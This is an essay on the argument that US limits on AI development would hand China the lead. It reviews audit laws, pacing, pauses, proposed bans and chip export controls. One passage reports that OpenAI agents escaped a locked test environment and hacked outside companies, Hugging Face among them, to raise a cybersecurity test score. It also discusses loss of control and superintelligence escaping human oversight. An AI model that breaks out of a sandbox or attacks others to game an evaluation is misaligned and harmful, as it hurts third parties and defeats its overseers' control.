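# Would Slowing Down AI Hand China the Lead? The Unilateral Restraint Objection

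## The objection and the kinds of restraint it is aimed at

The unilateral restraint objection is the argument that the United States should not limit its own development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because China would continue and take the lead. It has become the standard reply in Washington to proposals for slowing AI down. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there could be no moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Three years earlier, a Microsoft executive told a Vox reporter that Americans should first ask whether China would slow down if the United States did. The executive was sure it would not (Nonzero, *Fear not the Chinese bots*).

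The strength of the objection depends on the kind of limit proposed, how companies build AI, and where they get their chips.

### Models, chips and months

The argument is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading ones, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. All of these companies need compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) used to train and run models. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the on-paper performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Nvidia, an American company, designs roughly 90% of the processors of this type used for AI worldwide, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026).

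That dependence gives Washington leverage. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls limiting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends partly on how fast China can advance without those chips.

A lead is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, usually given in months. It can't be read directly from a gap in test scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Hajdari cites, put the top American model only 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026, but the Chinese developer could have been two months behind or ten. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot", in a speech covered by Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’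 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Both descriptions could be true, since a small difference in scores can take a long time to close, but neither shows how long a delay the United States could accept without losing its lead.

A follower can use progress that others have paid for instead of doing all the work itself. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities.

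### From audits to bans

Disclosure and testing laws are among the mildest restraints. They let companies build what they like, provided the companies publish how they manage the risks and, under the stricter laws, let an outsider check. California and New York passed such laws in 2025, and Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. The Illinois law is the first to make developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that each company writes its own framework for "catastrophic risks", such as a model helping to make weapons or escaping its developer's control, and the auditor checks only whether the company has followed it.

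Laws of this kind seem unlikely to slow anyone down much. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, the state measures that passed mostly mirror what the industry was already doing, while the more ambitious bills failed. Newer federal proposals would be stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

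Pacing goes a step further and slows the growth of AI capabilities without halting development. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the hope is to add "just enough drag" for safeguards to catch up. In September 2026, for example, Bores, Gounardes and other lawmakers behind the three state laws called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, but did not propose a speed (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

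A pause is a temporary halt to developing more capable frontier models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, would impose one until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Sanders's earlier Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, before the U.S. Senate (2026) since March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed protective legislation. That moratorium would limit compute without regulating the models themselves.

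The permanent part of the September bill, a ban on superintelligence, is the most severe limit now proposed. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, but the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), sets a much lower bar. The ban covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That wording might include systems that few researchers would call superintelligent, and the more systems the ban covers, the more ground the United States would give up if China did not follow. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti,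 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in the present Congress and that the prospect of China continuing alone has been one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions.

Opponents of regulation have used the China argument against restraints all along this scale. In 2024 they used it against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Johnson ruled out a moratorium, but in the same remarks he told reporters that AI needs independent auditors and transparency from developers.

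Some arithmetic shows why the kind of limit matters so much. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and both sides progress at the same steady speed. The leader then slows to a fraction s of that speed while the follower keeps going. Each month the follower makes one month's worth of progress and the leader makes s, so the gap shrinks by 1 − s, and the follower draws level after L / (1 − s) months. Take a lead of six months, purely as an illustration. A full pause uses it up in six months and half speed uses it up in twelve. A testing law that cost the leader 2% of its speed would take 25 years to do the same. (The sum assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's, which is doubtful if the follower has been copying.)

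An answer to the objection that works for one kind of restraint may therefore fail for another. Supporters of the Illinois law can reply that it would hardly slow the United States down, but supporters of a pause can't. Someone who wants a pause of a few months can say that the United States has a lead and should give up some of it, but a permanent ban would eventually use up any lead, however large. Supporters of a ban have to argue either that China can be brought to stop too or that a superintelligence nobody can control would be so bad that it hardly matters who builds it. That last argument doesn't help to defend a law about annual audits.

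### Unilateral, conditional and reciprocal restraint

Limits also differ in what they require of the other side. Unilateral restraint is a limit that one country or company accepts whatever its rivals do. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is an example, because it would bind American developers even if Beijing did nothing. Another is OpenAI's pause in model training in the summer of 2026, which followed a security breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

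Conditional restraint holds only while a stated condition is met, such as a minimum lead or a rival's good conduct. For example, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too (quoted in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

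Reciprocal restraint means limits that rivals accept in exchange for each other's. Sanders's model is the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Unlike a conditional limit, which one side can announce on its own and drop when the condition fails, a reciprocal limit requires a bargain and usually verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is complying. The United States and China have so far agreed on something much smaller, a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

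These labels depend on who counts as a rival. A pacing agreement among the American companies would be reciprocal for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would still be unilateral with respect to China, and Johnson's objection would apply in full. Roll Call reports Casar saying that some in the tech industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, which is an objection only to the unilateral form.

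### From the pause letter to the petition

American companies were warning about Chinese competitors before anyone proposed slowing AI as a whole. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would leave the country behind. The argument took its current form in 2023, when more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for at least six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. "What about China?" was an obvious response, and it drew early rebuttals. The columnist Ezra Klein pointed out that China's new AI rules were stricter than anything the United States was considering. Another rebuttal, published in Nonzero, was that the United States might lose by rushing, if AI threw American society into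 chaos while China held back and watched.

In 2024 two widely read essays proposed strategies for the AI race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a group of allied countries should scale up quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. By then a related idea had taken hold in Washington, that the first country to build AI of human-level generality would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. If that is right, giving up even a few months could have permanent consequences. The fear is of a China-led transition, in which the Chinese government directs the development of the first transformative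 AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did).

Transformer, which tells most of this history, argues that technology companies promoted the race story because it brought them contracts and lighter regulation. There is evidence for that, including the campaign against SB 1047, but this evidence does not settle whether the story is true. The article also acknowledges that some of the people telling the story have legitimate concerns.

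The debate changed in 2026 because AI companies themselves began calling for restraint. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI made a similar call the following week. Both companies were worried about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score better on a cybersecurity test. To many researchers this looked like a small, real case of misaligned AI, a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The larger fear is loss of control, when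 people can no longer correct or stop such a system.

A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a GitHub user's copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By August 2 it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text along with an estimate that the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

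The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Even so, they agreed on less than the list suggests. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, complained that the text was "softpedaling" the danger of extinction.

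The petition matters here because it concedes much of the objection. The signers wrote that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Johnson starts from nearly the same premise and concludes that the United States must keep going, whereas the signers concluded that someone should build the means for everyone to slow down together. The pressure they had in mind comes only partly from China. Martin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each feared the other would take advantage, and that both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

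By mid-September Amodei had published an essay calling for frontier AI development to be paced, and the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him within a day. The administration was not persuaded. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

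People who take the objection seriously have come to three conclusions. Some think the United States should not slow down at all, because China would not follow and the lead is too valuable to risk. Others would slow down but stay ahead, giving up part of the American lead to work on safety and using export controls to stop China from closing the rest. A third group would stop even if China did not, because they think a superintelligence nobody can control would be a catastrophe for Americans whichever country built it.

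## The premises the argument needs

Johnson's version of the objection fits in a sentence, but it leaves out most of the steps. To conclude from China's ambitions that the United States should not limit AI, someone has to believe all of the following about the limit in question:

1. The limit would materially slow the development of frontier models in the United States.
2. China would not slow down as well.
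3. China has the means to take the lead while the limit lasts.
4. Holding the lead gives a country a large and lasting advantage.
5. A China-led transition would be much worse than a US-led one.
6. That loss outweighs the danger that the limit would remove.
7. No conditional or reciprocal limit would avoid having to choose between the two.

### What each premise does

If a limit barely slows AI development in the United States, the country won't lose its lead because of it, whether or not the other six premises hold. The first question about any proposal is therefore how much delay it would cause.

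The premise that China would not slow down could be false in two ways. Beijing might choose to slow down, out of caution or because it has other priorities. Chinese companies might also slow down involuntarily, to the extent that their progress depends on American progress, because they would have less to copy. The Microsoft executive quoted in Nonzero ruled out only the first possibility.

Even if China is determined to continue, it might be unable to get ahead. The United States could then slow down for a while and keep its lead, as some advocates of a slowdown propose. The questions are how much compute China can get and whether a country that has been catching up could also overtake the leader.

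Premise 4 depends on what kind of technology AI is. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks who "won" electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power didn't change, and today every developed country has electricity. If AI is like that, coming second for a few years would be only a setback, but if the first superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, second place could be permanent. The premise also requires that the leading country control what it has built. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself end up at the top of the international order, and the leading country would then have gained nothing from its lead.

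Without premise 5 it makes no difference who leads. But "much worse" is ambiguous. A transition could be much worse for Americans without being much worse for humanity, so people who agree on the premise may not mean the same thing by it. The premise is also a comparison, so it depends on what the American government and American companies would do with such power, as well as on what Beijing would do.

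Premise 6 could be false even if a limit did hand China the lead and that was very bad, because the United States might be right to accept that outcome to prevent something worse. People who would stop even if China did not are denying this premise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, criticizes people who reject restraint but admit that humanity might need it to survive. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he says that for scenarios where humanity does need it, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". The premise depends on how likely a catastrophe is if nobody slows down, and how that compares with a China-led transition.

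If premise 7 fails, the argument still works against a limit that binds only the United States, but not against limits in general. Whether rivals can check on each other then becomes very important. Carlsmith sees a serious difficulty with such checks, because research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips, and any compute that escapes an agreement becomes more powerful as algorithms improve.

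None of the premises has to be certain. Someone who sees only a one in five chance that a limit would let China take the lead could still reject the limit if the loss would be enormous and the limit would do little for safety. Doubts about the first five premises reduce the expected loss, and premise 6 then has to hold for that smaller loss. But if any of the seven premises is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

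*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), gives a shorter reconstruction of a closely related view, that countries should dismantle AI regulation in order to win. It says this view assumes that a technological lead lasts, that oversight slows innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. These assumptions correspond roughly to premises 4, 1 and 6, and none of them is about whether China would slow down too. People who hold the view Abiri describes think an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk. The unilateral restraint objection requires only that the loss from one particular limit exceed the danger that limit removes.

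### Four theses about racing

In a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz breaks a related argument into four theses. The argument is that the United States should race to build AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage.

| Thesis | What it claims | Nearest premise of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Some possible AI technology would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage | 4, in its strongest form |
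| Beneficial US hegemony | Other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to gain that advantage first | 5 |
| Practical | The United States can build such AI in present circumstances, and soon enough to justify the investment | None: the objection is about what China can do (3) |
| Race optimality | Trying to build it is America's best bet for making its values prevail, even if rivals react with hostility | 6 and 7 |

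According to Mateusz, people usually argue about race optimality and treat the other three premises as background. That makes it easy to miss how much those three differ. Someone could believe that such a technology is possible but doubt that the United States can build it soon, or believe both and still not want any country to have it.

The four theses match the seven premises only loosely because the two arguments recommend different things. The theses support a deliberate race, such as the "Manhattan Project-like program" that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed to Congress in 2024. The objection only opposes a limit, so someone could accept it, reject any government crash programme, and want American companies to continue at the market's pace. Premise 5 is also easier to accept than the thesis next to it in the table, since someone can dread Chinese dominance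 without thinking American dominance would be good.

Race optimality takes into account China's reaction, which the objection tends to leave out. Its defenders could say that racing is worthwhile even if it provokes China to race too. More often, Mateusz notes, they say that China would race anyway. If American speed is part of what drives Chinese speed, whether premise 2 is true depends partly on American policy, and we can't infer what China would do after the United States slowed down from what it is doing now.

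### A testing law and a long pause

The premises that do the work change with the limit. For a disclosure and testing law, nearly everything depends on premise 1.

Alexander estimated the cost of such laws in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in late 2025. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, spend $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. He assumed that similar work would cost a large company $25 million and that training a model like GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1%. He thought the next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

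Anyone who accepts figures like these and still opposes a testing law because of China has to argue either that the race is so close that 1% or 2% could decide it, or that mild laws lead to severe ones. Alexander grants that activists start with small requests and move on to larger ones, so the second worry has some basis. But it adds an eighth premise to the argument, which is a prediction about American politics.

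Some rules that sound mild could slow the US down more. Alexander's example is Colorado's 2024 AI law, which requires institutions that use AI to make decisions about people to assess it for discrimination every year. That burden falls on schools, hospitals and small businesses, and he thinks China is most likely to win at putting AI to use. A licensing law could also slow the US down more, since a company might have to wait for permission, but how much depends on what the law replaces. Hashim and colleagues write that the licensing in Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the Act would add less delay than it seems to.

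Alexander also argues that safety laws might lengthen the American lead. California's law makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that transmit their location would be harder to smuggle into China. If he is right, a law could slow American companies slightly and slow Chinese ones more.

The remaining premises matter much less for a testing law. If the American law cost 1%, China's refusal to pass a similar one would make little difference, and a government can ask for an audit without first negotiating a treaty. Premise 6 still has to hold, but it compares only a slightly shorter lead with a modest gain in safety.

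If a pause lasts several years, premise 1 is true by definition. A long pause also makes premise 3 more plausible, because a country that could not take the lead in one year might manage it in five. The remaining questions are mainly whether China would carry on, whether the danger is great enough to justify the loss, and whether there is some way to stop together.

People who accept much of the objection disagree here. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He concludes that the United States probably needs an international deal, so he rejects premise 7. Amodei, whose essay Lifland is answering, opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build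 AI first" and partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His case against a pause therefore depends on premise 6 as well as on China.

The argument gets confused when people defend its premises with one limit in mind and apply its conclusion to another. A five-year halt might well give China the lead, but SB 1047 was a testing bill, so its opponents needed to estimate how much testing would slow developers down.

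### Does anyone propose a unilateral pause?

Many advocates of a pause say the objection targets a proposal they never made. In Alexander's comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter suggests that the United States and China negotiate a pause that each can monitor, and the opponent keeps replying that China would win if America paused alone. The supporter finally says, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" and offers some evidence. The campaign group PauseAI asks mainly for a treaty that China must also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is for enough major powers to show they are willing, so that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, who speaks at protests for a pause, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

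The opponent keeps asserting the first six premises, but the supporter is denying the seventh. The opponent never uses the good arguments for premise 7, though the supporter lists some of them: China might refuse an agreement, or sign one and then cheat.

Still, "almost nobody" is too strong. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is unilateral. In *Against SURA*, an essay from the autumn of 2026, Alexander himself criticises people who want to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Alexander's definition of this group, which covers people who think that a country convinced of the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI even if it expects others to keep racing. The objection applies directly to them, and they have to answer it by denying premise 6 or an earlier premise.

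A better reply than the one Alexander gives his opponent is that a proposal for mutual restraint may end up as unilateral restraint. This came up in a 2023 debate over *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, when defenders of a pause described it as a stop-gap until stronger international rules were in place. The essay's author answered that calling it a stop-gap did not mean a global pause would follow, and asked, "What if it doesn't?" A fair comparison would then have to include the case in which the United States pauses and no other country joins.

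Some current proposals begin with one side stopping. Lifland wants the United States to pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Irving (2026) defends a similar plan for a single company in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. The company would stop its capability research and resume if others didn't follow its example. By contrast, the plan in *Introducing Plan A*, another proposal from the AI Futures Project, depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. In its scenario, American analysts keep raising the objection, which is why Washington needs an agreement.

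If a pause of the first kind failed, the harm would depend on whether the pause really ended. Irving observes that a conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which companies tend not to do. He gives this as a reason why a company may find it no easier to promise a conditional pause than simply to pause. The same difficulty could arise when someone has to decide that the talks have failed. A government that had spent a year telling the public that AI might kill everyone might find it hard to end the pause, and its opponents can fairly ask how it would do so.

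The unilateral restraint objection applies even to moderate fallback plans. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is for the companies most worried about AI to arrange a pause among themselves. If those companies were all American, the pause would still be unilateral towards China.

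### Chip exports as a test of consistency

Someone who accepts premises 3, 4 and 5 believes that China could take the lead, that the lead matters enormously and that Chinese leadership would be terrible. That person should also want to keep China from getting what it needs to take the lead, and advanced chips are among the most important things it needs. They should therefore oppose selling those chips to China at least as strongly as they oppose safety rules, and more strongly if the chips would make a bigger difference than the rules would.

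Alexander thinks open chip sales would shrink America's lead far more than safety laws would. By the figures he uses, such sales could cut America's compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold, while safety laws would reduce it by 1% or 2%. Yet he found that prominent opponents of safety regulation favored selling the chips. His main example was David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who was trying to dismantle export controls. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a critique of Alexander's article, concedes that there is "a lot of motivated reasoning" in the claim that America must sell China its best chips in order to beat it.

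Supporters of exports have three replies, some stronger than others. One is that access to American chips keeps China from learning to make its own. Alexander answers that China will develop its own chips regardless, because it is determined not to depend on foreign industry. He may be right, but the disagreement is factual, and someone who fears a Chinese lead could sincerely hold the other view.

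Others say that shortages force Chinese researchers to become more efficient. Alexander asks them whether America should pass extremely strict safety laws to make its own researchers more efficient, and he says nobody accepts the suggestion. The third reply is that too large an American lead would alarm Beijing into working harder on chips, so America should keep its lead modest. But someone who wants a modest lead has little reason to object that a safety law would shrink it slightly.

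The test is good at identifying people who use the objection for convenience. It can't show that the objection is wrong, because an insincere person may still have a sound argument, and plenty of people pass, including Amodei, who opposes a pause and wants to restrict China's access to chips. The test also applies only to reasons involving China. Opposing a testing law because it is badly written doesn't commit someone to a position on exports.

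### The same argument in Beijing

The seven premises still make an argument if the two countries are swapped. A Chinese official could say that limits would slow China's developers, that the Americans would not follow, that the Americans obviously have the means to lead because they already do, and that a world run with American AI would be much worse for China. Johnson's refusal to consider a moratorium would help support the second claim. Each time a politician in one country says it will not slow down, the other country's version of the argument gets a little stronger.

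Alexander writes that China is having its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing to America. This leaves open how many Chinese officials and companies reason this way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a claim that the stronger forms of the race story come almost entirely from the West, and that the real race to human-level AI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

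Those companies can also use the argument on one another. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2026) finds it both in a jingoistic post by an American entrepreneur and in Alexander's own fallback plan, in which the more careful companies hurry ahead to gain time for safety work. He writes that the reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and therefore we should accelerate.

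Despite this symmetry, an American can consistently say that premise 5 is true and its Chinese counterpart false, because the two governments are different. But if both governments act on the argument, both race, and Mateusz points out that a race can leave each side worse off than before even if one of them gains power over the other. Two governments that foresaw this would each have a reason to look for a limit that binds both, but under premise 7 no such limit exists.

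## The case for not slowing down

People who oppose any slowdown disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some dismiss warnings of catastrophe, while others take them seriously and think the danger is a reason for the United States to stay ahead.

### What officials have said

Johnson made the argument repeatedly in September 2026, after the heads of the largest AI companies had endorsed a coordinated slowdown. On September 13 he told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). He also wanted to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). On September 15 he told reporters that losing the edge would have "serious national security implications for every American family" and rejected the idea of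 a transnational agency to regulate AI, Reuters reported.

In the same remarks Johnson said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." Bessent said that week that they could "stop any time", according to KTRH's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026). Their position is puzzling, because a month's delay helps China as much if American companies choose it as if Congress imposes it. Perhaps the two men don't expect the companies to slow down. A more charitable reading is that a company can restart whenever it likes, whereas Congress would have to repeal a law.

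On September 29 the companies' leaders met Trump and signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which contains voluntary commitments to internal controls and to internal and external review. Johnson argued that day, in *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (Speaker of the House Mike Johnson, 2026), that safety and innovation are compatible because safety work advances when innovation does.

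At an event hosted by Breitbart in early September, Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). In April he had estimated the American lead at only three to six months, as Curtis reported in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. Anyone who accepts both claims would consider almost any pause reckless.

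Even so, Bessent leaves room for some restraint. He told the AI companies that the government "cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). In October he criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026).

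Vice President J. D. Vance sounded less certain. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

In November 2026, CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He replied that the risks were manageable and that "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Taken literally, this condition allows measures such as a typical testing law or a pause of a few weeks, since neither would put American developers far behind. Trump added that China had no such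 restrictions, although it has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023.

### A lead as a safety measure

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the strategic case, starting from the belief that superintelligence would be dangerous. He had worked on the OpenAI team responsible for the problem of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and he considered that problem solvable but unsolved. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and make perhaps ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. During that year, developers would keep encountering new systems they did not fully understand.

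A larger lead would let a country develop AI more carefully. With a lead of one or two years, it could stop when a test went badly, move compute from building stronger models to safety research, and still be in front when it resumed, whereas with a lead of one or two months it would have to take each step immediately or lose first place. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. He therefore wants the United States to build up its margin early by putting the largest data centres on American soil, protecting the companies' secrets from Chinese spies and eventually bringing the work under a government project. He regards calls for an indefinite pause as naive about the threat from authoritarian states.

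This is a better argument than Johnson's because it explains why someone who fears AI might want to go faster. But it depends on two further claims. One is that American speed lengthens the lead. It may not if China is copying American models, and Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that Bessent himself told Congress that Chinese firms distil from closed American models. Aschenbrenner proposes much tighter security, which might work against theft but would do less about distillation, because distillation uses a model's outputs, which a company can hardly hide while selling access to the model.

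The other claim is that the leader would slow down when the time came. Aschenbrenner thinks each month of lead matters most during the burst of automated research, which is also when he wants the government to be ready to give up months of it. A president who thought second place meant ruin might never slow down, and then the lead would have added nothing to safety. Anthropic also values a lead over China but wants to start pacing AI development now.

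### Small risk, or a risk for the leader to manage

Trump drew on both views of the danger on the same Sunday in September. He complained that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, 2026). He also said that winning the competition would help to address the risks (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The two remarks are compatible if he meant that the extreme risks are imaginary and the ordinary ones manageable, but they support different policies.

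If loss of control is very unlikely, a limit designed to prevent it has drawbacks and almost no benefit. Losing even a little of the lead over China would then be enough to outweigh that benefit. People who hold this view should change their minds if the evidence of danger grows, and incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July are relevant evidence.

Those who think the danger is real but best handled by the leader must also believe that the United States would be more careful than China, and that the safety problems can be solved in the time its lead provides. They also have a reason to want testing and outside audits, since a leader that can't measure the danger won't know when to slow down and use its lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner belongs in this group. So do Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch, who responded to the 2023 pause letter in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk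 (Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*). They want the United States to keep increasing its lead "unless existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming". They don't say what would count as overwhelming, so a supporter of a pause could accept their rule and claim that the exception already applies.

### Whether the United States could start again

Opponents of a pause doubt supporters' frequent claim that the country could end it if it went badly, because a frontier AI programme would lose people and money in the meantime. Companies order chips and sign power contracts years ahead, using capital from investors who expect better models. If Washington halted development, some of those orders would lapse and the suppliers would find other customers. Researchers would take other jobs, some of them abroad. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* warned in 2023 that a pause would push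 research towards countries with looser rules.

American nuclear power is an example of how hard a restart can be. Utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about three decades after the 1970s. When a Georgia utility built two more, its suppliers and crews were inexperienced, and it finished about seven years late at more than twice the planned cost.

The obvious reply is that three decades is much longer than any pause of months, and that the chips and data centres would still be there when a short pause ended. Opponents of a pause sometimes say this themselves. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* also argued that computing power would accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump when it ended. If so, a country could recover much of the lost ground quickly, which weakens the claim that a pause is irreversible, though the jump might itself be dangerous. The speed of recovery depends on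 how fast researchers and investors would return after a halt of a given length, and how many would have gone to China in the meantime. Export controls make it hard for those who go to get American chips there. No country has halted a frontier AI programme for long enough to measure these effects.

The legal argument may be stronger. A new agency acquires staff and supporters, and if Congress took years to agree on a halt, it might take years to agree to end it. That is a good reason to write an expiry date into any pause, though that wouldn't help if Congress kept renewing the pause.

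### Cheating and deterrence

Opponents also say that nobody could check whether China was observing a pause. Aschenbrenner made the related argument that a treaty would be unstable because a country could break out of it with a few months of automated research. One reply is that inspectors could at least watch large data centres, so the strength of the objection depends on how much a country could achieve with hidden compute. The objection applies only to a reciprocal pause, because a purely unilateral one involves no Chinese promise to check.

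The argument from deterrence is that weakness invites aggression. Prasad and Welch distinguish races with a finish line, such as a marathon, where the winner stays the winner, from races without one. In the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, either side could answer the other's new battleships with more of its own, so what mattered was their relative strength at any given time. Prasad and Welch put AI in this second group. They argue that if China moved ahead even briefly, Xi Jinping might see what he thought was a brief chance to attack Taiwan. They use the historian Nick Mulder's term "temporal claustrophobia" for the pressure to act immediately that leaders feel when they think their position is about to get worse.

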